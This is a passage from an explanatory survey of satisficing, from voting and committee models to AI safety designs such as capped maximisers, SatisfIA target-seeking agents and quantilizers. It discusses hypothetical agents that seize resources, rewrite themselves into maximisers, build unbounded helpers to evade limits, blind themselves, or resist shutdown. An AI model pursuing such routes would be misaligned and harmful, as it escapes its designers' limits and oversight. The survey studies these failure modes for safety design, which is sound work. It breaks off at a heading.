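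The general theorem requires winning parties to keep their platforms. A losing party that has not yet tried every platform must have at least some fixed minimum chance of trying one that is new to it. The number of platforms must also be finite, voters' preferences must not change, and there must be no ties. Under these conditions, the winning platform enters a set called the top cycle with probability one and never leaves it.

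The top cycle is the smallest set of platforms in which each member beats every platform outside the set. On a left-right line like the one above, it contains only the platform closest to the median voter. With several policy dimensions it may be much larger, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which platform A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winning platform may then keep changing forever within the set.

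In the proof, losing parties try new platforms, so any winner outside the top cycle eventually meets a challenger from inside it, and policy moves into the top cycle. Policy then stays there, because a winning platform remains until another beats it and no platform outside the top cycle can beat one inside. The proof does not depend on how clever the challengers are. Bendor and colleagues show that better-informed challengers mainly speed up the process.

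The losing party does not settle at the centre, because even if both parties adopt the same platform, one still loses, becomes dissatisfied and starts searching again. The government's policy becomes moderate, while the opposition may stand anywhere. Bendor and colleagues then let candidates care about vote share and policy as well as victory, and let their aspirations rise and fall with experience. Identical platforms last only if candidates care about policy alone.

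With several policy dimensions, the top cycle may include every platform, in which case the theorem rules none of them out. Bendor and colleagues therefore simulated elections in two dimensions. They used the size of the uncovered set to measure how far each electorate was from having a clear majority winner. A platform belongs to this set unless some rival beats both it and everything it beats. When the set was small, winning platforms clustered near the centre, even if challengers searched blindly, and they scattered as the set grew. The pattern was weaker but still present when challengers searched close to their own favourite policies.

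These parties reach a moderate policy with very little optimisation because voters select between the two platforms, comparing them accurately at every election. In a large electorate, satisficing voters could also select a moderate platform. Since a party's lead depends only on s₁ − s₂, the platform that satisfies more people wins, even if many others abstain. Under the two conditions above, the winning platform would end up at the available position that satisfies the most voters, which for a bell curve is the one nearest the centre. This would happen at any tolerance, including levels at which vote-maximising parties move apart. A government can therefore be moderate even when both voters and parties satisfice, provided that losing triggers a change of platform.

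### Committees of five

In small committees, people with thresholds can negotiate a result directly. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) compared the choices of experimental committees with the predictions of many theories. The best predictor was the majority-rule equilibrium, an option that no majority would replace with another. In one game no such option existed, but the outcomes still clustered.

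Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, try to explain this clustering with satisficing. They simulate eight earlier experiments in which five people chose a point on a plane by majority vote, and each person's payment depended on how close the chosen point was to their own ideal point.

Every simulated member starts with an aspiration circle of radius zero, so only their ideal point is good enough. Members take turns proposing the point on their own circle closest to the current option. The committee votes between the two, and the winner becomes the current option. The circles then expand, which lowers the members' standards. The process ends when the current option is inside at least three members' circles.

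How aspirations adjust makes a large difference to the predictions. In the best of four versions, each circle grows by 1% of its distance from the current option and can shrink when that option moves closer. Averaged over the eight games, this version's predictions miss the average experimental outcome by 6.3 units on the experiments' coordinates. Two versions in which the circles grow by a fixed amount miss by 15 and 17 units.

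A non-satisficing benchmark, the point that loses to the fewest others in majority votes, does slightly better than the best satisficing version, with an average miss of 5.0. The mean of the members' ideal points misses by 13.0, so these committees did not just average their members' preferences. Grofman and Godfrey ran each simulation only one to three times and compared only average outcomes. Their results show that satisficing can roughly reproduce the average committee outcome, but they don't show how far a single committee's outcome might be from that average.

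Other experiments suggest that acceptability thresholds can matter more than majority preference. In *Test of a Level of Aspiration Model of Group Decision Making*, groups tended to choose the option acceptable to every member, even when a majority preferred another.

The table sets out the assumptions and outcomes of the models. The first four rows refer to a bell-curve electorate.

| Model | How people choose | How parties or proposers behave | Outcome |
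|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Nearest party; everyone votes | Maximise votes | Both parties at the median |
| Hinich and Ordeshook | Nearest party; abstain beyond a cut-off | Maximise votes | Apart if the cut-off is below 1.18 |
| Yang and colleagues | Satisfice; abstain if neither party satisfies | Maximise votes | Apart if tolerance is below 0.807 |
| Same model, compulsory voting | Satisfice; toss a coin if neither party satisfies | Maximise votes | Both parties at the centre |
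| Machado and Venegeroles | Satisfice, with any smooth satisfaction curve | Maximise votes | Near the mean voter if tolerance is very high; apart if it is low |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | Satisfice, as in Yang and colleagues | Each member seeks votes | Each party shrinks to one position, if it starts close enough |
| Jones and colleagues | Favour nearer candidates; may abstain or choose a third party | Maximise votes | Together or apart, depending on how divided the voters are |
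| Bendor and colleagues | Preferred platform; everyone votes | Winners stay, losers search | On a left-right line, winner nearest the median; loser keeps moving |
| Grofman and Godfrey | Majority vote; stop when three of five are satisfied | Members propose from aspiration circles that adjust | Roughly matches average committee choices |

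## A single agent with a threshold

The satisficing voter in the election models has little power. The voter chooses between only two platforms, both written by other people, and one vote among millions almost never decides the result. By contrast, a powerful AI agent with a threshold may search a vast range of plans, write new ones itself and carry out its choice alone.

Suppose one choice in a hundred falls on an option that looks good enough but would be a disaster. In an election with a million voters, that option gets about 10,000 votes and loses, but a single agent carries it out one time in a hundred. The options also differ, because parties competing for votes have a reason to offer platforms that many people can accept, while an agent writes its own plans without such competition.

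### Three rules called satisficing

Researchers use the word "satisficer" for at least three kinds of agent. If U is the agent's utility and t its threshold, they are:

- the expectation satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least t;
- the chance maximiser, which picks the plan with the highest probability that U reaches t;
- the capped maximiser, which picks the plan with the highest expected value of min(U, t), so that utility above t counts for nothing.

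The expectation satisficer is the closest to Simon's house seller. An online discussion, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, describes it as taking the first action it finds that meets the threshold, and distinguishes it from the capped maximiser.

Suppose an agent values each paperclip at one unit, has a target of nine and can choose among five plans:

| Plan | Possible results | Expected paperclips | Chance of nine or more | Expected paperclips, counting no more than nine |
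|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the old machine | 90% ten, 10% none | 9.0 | 90% | 8.1 |
| Work by hand | 80% ten, 20% eight | 9.6 | 80% | 8.8 |
| Use the new machine | 95% nine, 5% none | 8.55 | 95% | 8.55 |
| Play a lottery | 1% two thousand, 99% none | 20 | 1% | 0.09 |
| Seize a factory | 99.9% a million, 0.1% none | 999,000 | 99.9% | 8.99 |

Without the factory, an ordinary maximiser plays the lottery, a chance maximiser uses the new machine and a capped maximiser works by hand. An expectation satisficer may use the old machine, work by hand or play the lottery, depending on which it considers first. Once the factory is available, all three maximisers seize it. The expectation satisficer might seize it too, but it might also work by hand.

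The chance maximiser and the capped maximiser still rank every plan and take the top one. They differ from an ordinary maximiser only in their utility scale. The chance maximiser assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome with nine or more paperclips and 0 to any other outcome. The capped maximiser values a million paperclips the same as nine. Both still gain from being more certain of the first nine paperclips, although a tenth adds nothing.

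*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If spending a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the agent's best plan uses all available energy.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the same difficulty in an agent that seems to have finished making its ten paperclips. The agent can always gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. The guide also suggests that short time horizons should make large investments less worthwhile. If the paperclips only count at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can help, though it may still go to extremes before then.

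Current AI systems do not seem to behave like this. Jemal Young, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2026 that models satisfice in practice and do not keep trying to become more certain that a task is done. The observation is informal, and these models do not maximise a written utility function, so it is weak evidence about agents that do. The tasks are also getting longer. Young quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that a model's actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks".

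Some work on language models uses "satisficing" for methods that combine thresholds with maximising. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which steers a model's answers towards one main objective while requiring other criteria only to reach set minimums. The method still optimises the main objective, and the paper leaves open whether SITAlign reduces the harm from optimising a proxy too hard.

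### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Of the three agents, only the expectation satisficer (from here on, "satisficer") can accept a modest plan when a more extreme one scores higher. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer may not remain one if it can rewrite its own code.

Because a satisficer sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected utility,

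E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists],

unless other agents penalise the maximiser for being one. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its target. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. If rewriting its code is simple, this is the easier route. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers manage to forbid every version of this move, they should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous.

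The inequality establishes less than the title suggests. A satisficer looks only for an expected utility that meets its threshold, not for the higher of two. So the inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is, but not that the agent has a reason to prefer the change. That reason has to come from Armstrong's claim that rewriting is easier, which depends on how the agent is built and which plans it considers first.

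A reader called BruceyB described a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take a prize of nine or refuse it and get ten.

If Sally wins the toss, nine paperclips meet her target, so as a satisficer she takes them. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would take ten instead, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

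The example depends on Sally's target being nine, the most that any strategy can achieve in this game. If her target were 8.5, she would already meet it and could stay as she is. Even with a target of nine, she doesn't need a full conversion, because a firm commitment to refuse the first prize would give the same expected nine paperclips.

Some agents choose a whole strategy in advance instead of judging each move as it comes. Such an agent would include the refusal in its strategy. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers of this type would often behave like maximisers without rewriting anything. But that follows only when the target is close to the best achievable result. Another reader pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, the agent can still choose among them by whatever tie-breaking rule it had before.

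### Two replies

A capped maximiser in Sally's place would have no reason to change. It counts both nine and ten paperclips as nine, so its expected value is 8.5 whichever prize it takes. It may even have a strong reason to avoid becoming an ordinary maximiser. With the first four plans in the table, an ordinary maximiser would play the lottery, which would reduce the capped value from 8.8 to 0.09.

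A reader of Armstrong's post gave an extreme version of the lottery, with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so a satisficer with a target of nine accepts the gamble. An ordinary maximiser also prefers it to a guaranteed nine paperclips, while a capped maximiser assigns it almost no value.

Armstrong answered that a capped agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. The capped agent handles absurd gambles better than the expectation satisficer does. But the fact that it has no incentive to change itself should do little to reassure a safety designer, because it would seize the factory without changing itself.

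The other reply applies to the satisficer itself. If its expected utility is already above the target, it has no need to change. In the same discussion, a reader accepted this but thought the condition would often fail. A satisficer generally starts a task below its target, since otherwise it would have no reason to act. Its protection against extreme plans then depends on finding an ordinary plan that meets the target. This is more likely when the target is undemanding, and impossible when only extreme plans can reach it.

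One might add a requirement that expected utility never fall below the threshold once the agent has passed it. A participant in the discussion objected that the agent could satisfy this by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its estimate cannot fall if no new information arrives.

A target that is out of reach causes trouble in much simpler systems as well. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among actions with unknown rewards. It discusses a rule that values each action by

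share of past trials × (average reward − satisfaction level).

Suppose one lever pays 0.4 on average and another pays 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the better lever meets it and the agent settles on that lever. If the threshold is 0.8, both fall short. Each pull increases a lever's share of trials, which gives its shortfall more weight, so the agent keeps switching between the two. In the long run, it pulls the worse lever a third of the time. Here the only result is wasted effort, but an agent that can write its own plans would keep searching and might eventually reach drastic ones.

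### What happens above the threshold

A satisficer with an easy target may still choose a drastic plan, because its rule allows any plan that meets the target. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong wrote that many pathological behaviours are compatible with satisficing. The definition doesn't require an agent to make the least effort or disturb the world as little as possible, though people usually imagine a satisficer that does both. A reader added that if making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes little more effort than just making the paperclips, the agent may choose whichever plan its search finds first.

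Simon's house seller has the same freedom, but none of the offers is catastrophic and the buyers set their order. An AI agent's own search determines the order in which it considers solutions, so another reader of the 2015 post defined a satisficer by its utility function, its threshold and that order.

This reader's example was a system that keeps a room at the right brightness. If it considers solutions in order of increasing effort and harmful side effects, it will try adjusting the curtains early, consider launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and almost certainly never reach a mission to destroy the sun.

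The safety here comes from the order in which the agent considers plans, and the threshold only lets it stop before it reaches the bad ones. A strict order would require the agent to solve a second optimisation problem by finding the plan with the least effort and harm among all those that pass. That puts strong optimisation pressure on the measure of effort and harm, which is itself a proxy. Arbital warns that such pressure tends to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. The reader preferred a looser order in which effort generally rises, partly because the strict one would lose the computational simplicity that makes satisficing useful.

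Thresholds on several goals might also narrow the choice. A reader of Armstrong's 2011 post argued that an agent with minimum standards for hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to neglect the rest, since many of them are connected. Armstrong replied that two such standards, N₁ for U₁ and N₂ for U₂, reduce to one, because the agent can require a positive expected value of

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂).

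This combined standard is stricter than the original pair. Suppose that under some plan, a coin toss decides which goal exceeds its standard by 1 and which falls short by 0.5. Each goal exceeds its standard by 0.25 on average, so the plan meets both original standards. But the smaller figure is always −0.5, so the plan fails the combined one. Neither version restricts anything the designers left off the list, except through its connections with the goals they included.

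Armstrong also tried to build the missing restraint into the design. He wanted a satisficer with goal u to give little help to a maximiser of u and little resistance to a minimiser of u. In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), he imagined one agent that designs the satisficer and another that can veto the design. The designer wants u to be high and some unknown quantity v to be low, while the agent with the veto mainly wants v to be high. The designer would dislike a satisficer that raised v, and the other agent would veto one that lowered it. Because the designer does not know what v is, the satisficer should leave almost everything except u roughly unchanged.

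A reader called jessicata found a gap in this. The satisficer could randomly choose whether a maximiser or a minimiser of v takes over the world, with the odds set so that the expected value of v stays the same. Every possible outcome would then be extreme, even though the expected value was moderate.

### Maximising helpers

A satisficer that doesn't modify its own code can still build a maximiser to do its task. Armstrong raised this possibility in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), where a subagent is any helper that an AI creates to carry out its task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, also objects in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that building a maximiser is an effective way to satisfice.

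Suppose the satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and writes a program that makes as many as possible. The satisficer expects the program to pass the target easily, so it does nothing more. The program has no threshold and keeps going. Even if the designers gave the satisficer a reason to shut down when it finishes, that reason does not apply to the program.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but the satisficer may also approve of building a maximiser, so nothing ensures that satisficing will continue. A satisficer can also end up maximising at some step in its own reasoning, where taking the highest-ranked candidate may be as easy as taking any good one.

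Limits on the agent's resources can fail in the same way. If designers allow it only a certain amount of computing, it can use that computing to build a helper that has no such limit. Banning helpers would require defining them, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. A helper might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. The agent could still build any kind of helper that the definition missed.

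In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong considered measuring how much information a helper processes. Suppose a paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals all the others. Before going to sleep, an agent can program a robot to open a door after the right one is announced. A robot that ignores the announcement succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens always succeeds, so the difference shows that the listening robot has some ability to decide.

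Adding a guard makes the measurement harder. A robot with a powerful enough bomb can kill the guard without looking, whereas an unarmed robot has to negotiate or deceive, which takes more thinking. Yet the armed robot is hardly less dangerous. Armstrong thought the approach would probably fail without some further idea. The remedies he considered more promising included restricting the agent to a fixed set of outputs and limiting its influence, whether direct or through helpers.

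A reader of the 2015 post gave a reason to doubt that a satisficer would build a maximising helper. People find it very hard to build AI helpers that pursue their goals, and an agent would face the same difficulty. The easiest helper for it to make might be a copy of itself, another satisficer. Building a maximising helper is therefore less likely to be the first plan that meets the threshold. The argument is weaker for an agent that is much more capable than its designers or has ready-made tools for building AI.

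### Agents that do not become maximisers

A satisficer can become a maximiser because its test has no upper limit. If any plan passes, the highest-scoring plan does too. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described agents that reject expected utilities that are too high as well as too low.

In his example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be strictly between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it has to fix its choices beforehand, it can choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which gives an expected utility of (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5. These preferences are circular, so no consistent ranking of the actions could produce them. Every consistent ranking gives an expected utility outside the range. For example, always choosing the higher utility gives (5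 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 8.3.

If the agent can wait until it knows which action is no longer available, it takes the action worth 5 whenever it can and otherwise tosses a coin between the actions worth 0 and 10. Its expected utility is 5 in every case, so it has no reason to change its code.

This stability depends on the numbers. If the actions give 0, 4 and 11, an agent that can choose only between 0 and 4 cannot get more than 4. It would do better to commit beforehand to the circular choices, which again average 5. Agents like this do not generally tend to become maximisers, but they may well become another kind of agent.

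A range limits the expected number of paperclips but not how the agent produces them. If the range is eight to ten, the agent cannot seize the factory and keep a million paperclips, but it can seize the factory and scrap all but nine, for an expected total of 8.99. Armstrong acknowledged this weakness, noting that the agent can combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency.

An agent with such a range may also have a reason to avoid information, because its goal concerns its own estimate. Suppose it wants to assign a claim a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video recording would show whether the claim is true. If its current estimate is 0.5, it does best by not watching the recording.

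## Agents that aim at a target value

Armstrong's last design put an upper limit on expected utility as well as a lower one, but his example involved a single choice among three actions. Most tasks take many steps, and chance events can push the agent's expected utility above or below its range. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops planning algorithms for agents that aim for such a range.

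A SatisfIA agent sent out for apples aims to bring home a set number on average, rather than at least that number or as many as it can. The target can be for any measurable quantity, including those where more is not better, such as global temperature.

### The basic algorithm

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) starts with the case of a single quantity. The agent has a model of its task that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest total of that quantity it could expect from each state and after each action. It can meet any target within the range for the starting state, but none outside it.

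An agent can meet such a target in a simple but disastrous way. If the target is halfway between the two extremes, the agent can toss a coin and then either maximise or minimise for the whole task. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by average temperature, might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The two temperatures would average out to the target, but either outcome would be catastrophic. Armstrong's earlier design had this same flaw, which jessicata found.

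The actual algorithm looks for intermediate actions at every step:

1. For each action, take the current target if it lies within that action's range. Otherwise take the nearest end of the range.
2. Pick one action whose own target is at or below the current target, and one whose own target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
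4. Observe the next state and give it a new target, at the same relative position in its range as the action's target had in the action's range.

Suppose the agent is at home with a target of 2.5 apples. It can walk to a market, take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of getting there before closing time, or stay home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

| First action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target for this action |
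|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can meet the target just by taking the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The agent meets it by buying six apples with 25% probability and three with 75% probability. If the bus is late, the new target is zero. The average over both cases is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

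The agent could also walk to buy three apples with a probability of five in six, and otherwise stay at home. The average is again 2.5 apples.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the target if the starting target is achievable, the model predicts the probabilities correctly, and the task is finite and never returns the agent to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the last step, showing that neither the mixing in step 3 nor the rescaling in step 4 changes the average. If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails. For example, if the bus actually arrives in time on only half of occasions, the agent that takes it brings home 1.875 apples on average.

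Even with a correct model, the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that takes the bus comes home with nothing a third of the time and with six apples a sixth of the time. This matters much more for a task the agent performs only once than for a weekly errand, where it matters little because the household can raise the next target after a bad week.

The algorithm doesn't rule out extreme behaviour either. When an action's target is at either end of its range, the agent must maximise or minimise from then on, as the walker does by buying as few apples as possible. One remedy is to calculate the ranges from two more moderate policies, which narrows the set of targets the agent can accept.

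### Several criteria at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lets the target be a region in a space with one dimension for each criterion. The agent has to bring the expected totals inside that region without adding the criteria up into a single score. For example, if the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, the criteria could be the number of apples, the number of oranges and the money spent.

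The achievable totals form an interval when there is one criterion, but with several they form a shape that may have very many corners. Calculating that shape for every state would take a lot of computation, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies. For d criteria they need d + 1 policies, so two criteria give a triangle and three give a tetrahedron. The agent can reach any point in the simpler shape by mixing the reference policies.

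For example, suppose one reference policy buys nothing, another buys 12 apples for €6, and a third buys 6 apples for €8. A target of 6 apples for €4 lies inside the triangle they form, because using the three policies with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% gives those averages. With that mixture, the household would get no apples on two trips in five, so here too the agent looks for intermediate actions. In each state it picks one candidate action freely and another in the direction of each corner. It then gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the expected totals inside the target region.

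The number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so an agent cannot compare them all in a large task. With reference policies, the work of preparation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The work at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and polynomially with the number of criteria. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of criteria.

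A criterion can also apply to the probability of an event. Designers could require an agent to have at least a 95% probability of delivering a parcel and at most a 0.01% probability of injuring someone. Unlike a target for the average, this limits bad outcomes directly, but only those that the designers list and the model can predict.

SatisfIA describes its approach as fundamentally different from satisficing, because a satisficer still has an objective for which more is better. The mathematical difference is smaller than this suggests. If the target is a range that extends up to the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. Dima and colleagues point out that it may later stop being one, because the range can shrink until its upper end is below the maximum. Such an agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

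### Choosing among acceptable plans

An agent that aims at a target has many acceptable plans, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best plan. The agent could choose among the acceptable plans at random, and Dima and colleagues agree that this offers some protection, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But project members argued against relying on chance alone, because drawing at random from complete plans takes too much computation in long tasks and harmful plans may make up too large a share of the acceptable ones. The project therefore uses the freedom in step 2 to favour actions that do well on general safety criteria.

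One such criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. In the simplest case, where every sequence of actions leads with certainty to a different future, it equals the natural logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about. A state with ten possible futures scores 2.3, and one with a million scores 13.8. Avoiding high scores keeps the agent out of positions where a malfunction could do great damage. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks.

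Some simpler criteria that Heitzig devised to discourage extreme actions can lead to them instead. In one of his examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion favours actions that keep the target near the middle of what the agent can still achieve. An agent following it harvests six apples, six more, then two, and rests for the remainder of the week. Another criterion penalises large changes on any one day. An agent following that one does nothing for four days, then harvests two, six and six. Both criteria lead to two days of maximum effort because they consider only one step at a time, whereas disordering potential takes the whole remaining task into account.

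A third rule of thumb keeps each action's target close to the current target, to make the totals vary less. In the market example it favours the bus, whose target is exactly 2.5. But the totals from the bus plan vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.1 apples, compared with 1.1 for the mixture of walking and staying in.

A safety criterion is itself a proxy, so the project advises against always taking the action that scores best on it. Instead, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty). If two actions have penalties of 1 and 2, it takes the safer one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 99% of the time when β is 5. Cross and colleagues used the same kind of rule, with β as the optimisation pressure, to show the damage from optimising a proxy. With a low β, the agent often takes actions that the criteria rate as dangerous, while a high β makes it rely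 more on the criteria being right. The project recommends keeping β fairly low but has no way to calculate a safe value.

The project's researchers hope that target ranges will weaken Goodhart's law, but these ranges, like Armstrong's, do not restrict how the agent meets them. One better goal they suggest is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. That goal leaves out almost everything else people care about, so the safety criteria would have to exclude all the harmful ways of meeting it.

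One critic argued that the real danger is conflict between goals. An agent that aims for only a few trillion paperclips may still have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The project responded that an AI system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. This seems reasonable, but the planning algorithm doesn't provide these safeguards. The project also sets aside the earlier problem of maximising helpers, in which an agent causes others to maximise on its behalf.

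Finally, the project assumes that designers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model. Today's leading AI agents are built around large neural networks that learn both together, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Learning to hit a target

Before turning to planning, the project tried to build targets into Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. In each state, the first version instead aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, so λ = 0 meant minimising and λ = 1 meant maximising.

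In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, the total reward rose linearly with λ, so the designers could predict the effect of a given setting. In a small boat-racing game, the relationship looked quadratic. In one constructed example, the average total was 20λ², so setting λ to 0.5 produced 5, rather than the 10 that a linear relationship would have given.

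A second version started from a target for the whole task and rescaled it after every step, much as the planning algorithm does. Training was unstable, and a cruder method that subtracted each reward from the target gave better results. Subtraction doesn't guarantee that the remaining target is achievable, because an agent that aims for 10 and immediately receives 15 has a new target of −5, which may be impossible. But it lets the agent make up for earlier errors if enough of the task remains. Some agents learned to take large rewards early, overshoot, and then avoid rewards until the total came back down.

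Maximising is easier to learn than aiming at a target because the agent only has to rank the actions correctly. If two actions are worth 10 and 20 but the agent estimates 1 and 2, a maximiser still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 15 would wrongly conclude that it can't reach the target.

A later version trained two reference policies separately. After 100,000 training steps its estimates were still too low, but after a million, rescaling did as well as subtraction. However, the method performed poorly at the simple task of finding the exit from an empty grid. These experiments came from a two-month internship, so they are weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary simulations in which learning looked workable for a single criterion.

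### Recent satisficing learners

Other researchers give learning agents a threshold instead of an exact target, mostly in bandit problems. The usual measure of performance, regret, adds up how far each choice falls short of the best option. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below the threshold S:

satisficing regret = Σ max(S − r, 0),

where r is the average reward of the option chosen in each round. If three options pay 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on average and the threshold is 0.5, an agent that takes the middle option for 1,000 rounds has an ordinary regret of 300 and a satisficing regret of zero.

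If some option's average reward is above the threshold and average rewards never change, a learner can keep its expected satisficing regret below a fixed limit, however many rounds it plays. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a single change at an unknown time is generally enough to remove this limit. The regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This growth is slow, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. A fixed limit is still possible if one option stays above the threshold throughout and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory.

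In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) add resource limits to the problem. For example, a cloud service may have to meet a quality target with a fixed computing budget. Their algorithm first runs an ordinary reward-seeking learner and averages its choices into a candidate policy. It then tests the candidate by using it, and starts again if the evidence no longer shows that the candidate meets the threshold within the budget.

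When some policy can meet the threshold within the budget, the expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit. When none can, ordinary regret grows at nearly the same rate as it does for the reward-seeking learner. In simulated pricing problems with an unattainable threshold, Feng and colleagues found ordinary regret comparable to that of a benchmark based on Thompson sampling, a standard optimising method. In this method, the threshold prevents unnecessary searching but does little to limit optimisation pressure, because every candidate comes from a learner designed to maximise reward.

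The November 2026 study *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* tests the rule from the earlier two-lever example in 1,000 simulations with eight options. When the threshold lay midway between the averages of the best two options, the rule had lower ordinary regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing method. But only the best option passes such a threshold, so satisficing amounts to maximising, and setting the threshold requires knowing the two highest averages in advance. The researchers also plotted Thompson sampling as a baseline but drew no conclusion about whether satisficing beats it.

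When no option could meet the threshold, the rule's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A version that lowers the threshold as evidence comes in had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. Simon's house seller also lowers an aspiration level, but this threshold always stays above the best average observed so far, so no option meets it and the agent increasingly favours whichever looks best. This reduces regret by making the agent more like a maximiser, which is useful when the reward is trustworthy but risky when the reward is only a proxy.

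## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A SatisfIA agent limits how much it achieves and relies on separate safety criteria to rule out harmful ways of achieving it. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the agent's choice of actions directly. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of ordinary actions such as those people would take in the same position. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

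### The rule and its bound

If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 if it is not.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. When q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

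Suppose the paperclip agent from earlier bases its choices on the habits of human workers, who seize a factory once in 100,000 tasks:

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Workers | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a factory | 999,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Play a lottery | 20 | 0.999% | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Work by hand | 9.6 | 19% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Use the old machine | 9.0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
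| Use the new machine | 8.55 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser would seize the factory every time. The 0.1-quantilizer does so once in 10,000 tasks and usually works by hand.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because the rule either divides its probability by q or reduces it. If h(a) is the expected harm from action a, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a).

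Expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If ordinary actions lead to a disaster with probability 1 in 100,000, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The factory example reaches this limit because the harmful plan is at the top of the ranking. If the harmful actions were all near the bottom, the quantilizer would never take them.

The bound also applies to building a maximiser as a helper, which satisficers have no reason to avoid. If people in the agent's position would almost never build a maximiser, a quantilizer will seldom build one either. MIRI makes this argument for quantilizers that treat such delegation as bizarre. The protection weakens if handing tasks to powerful AI systems becomes ordinary.

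### What the guarantee assumes

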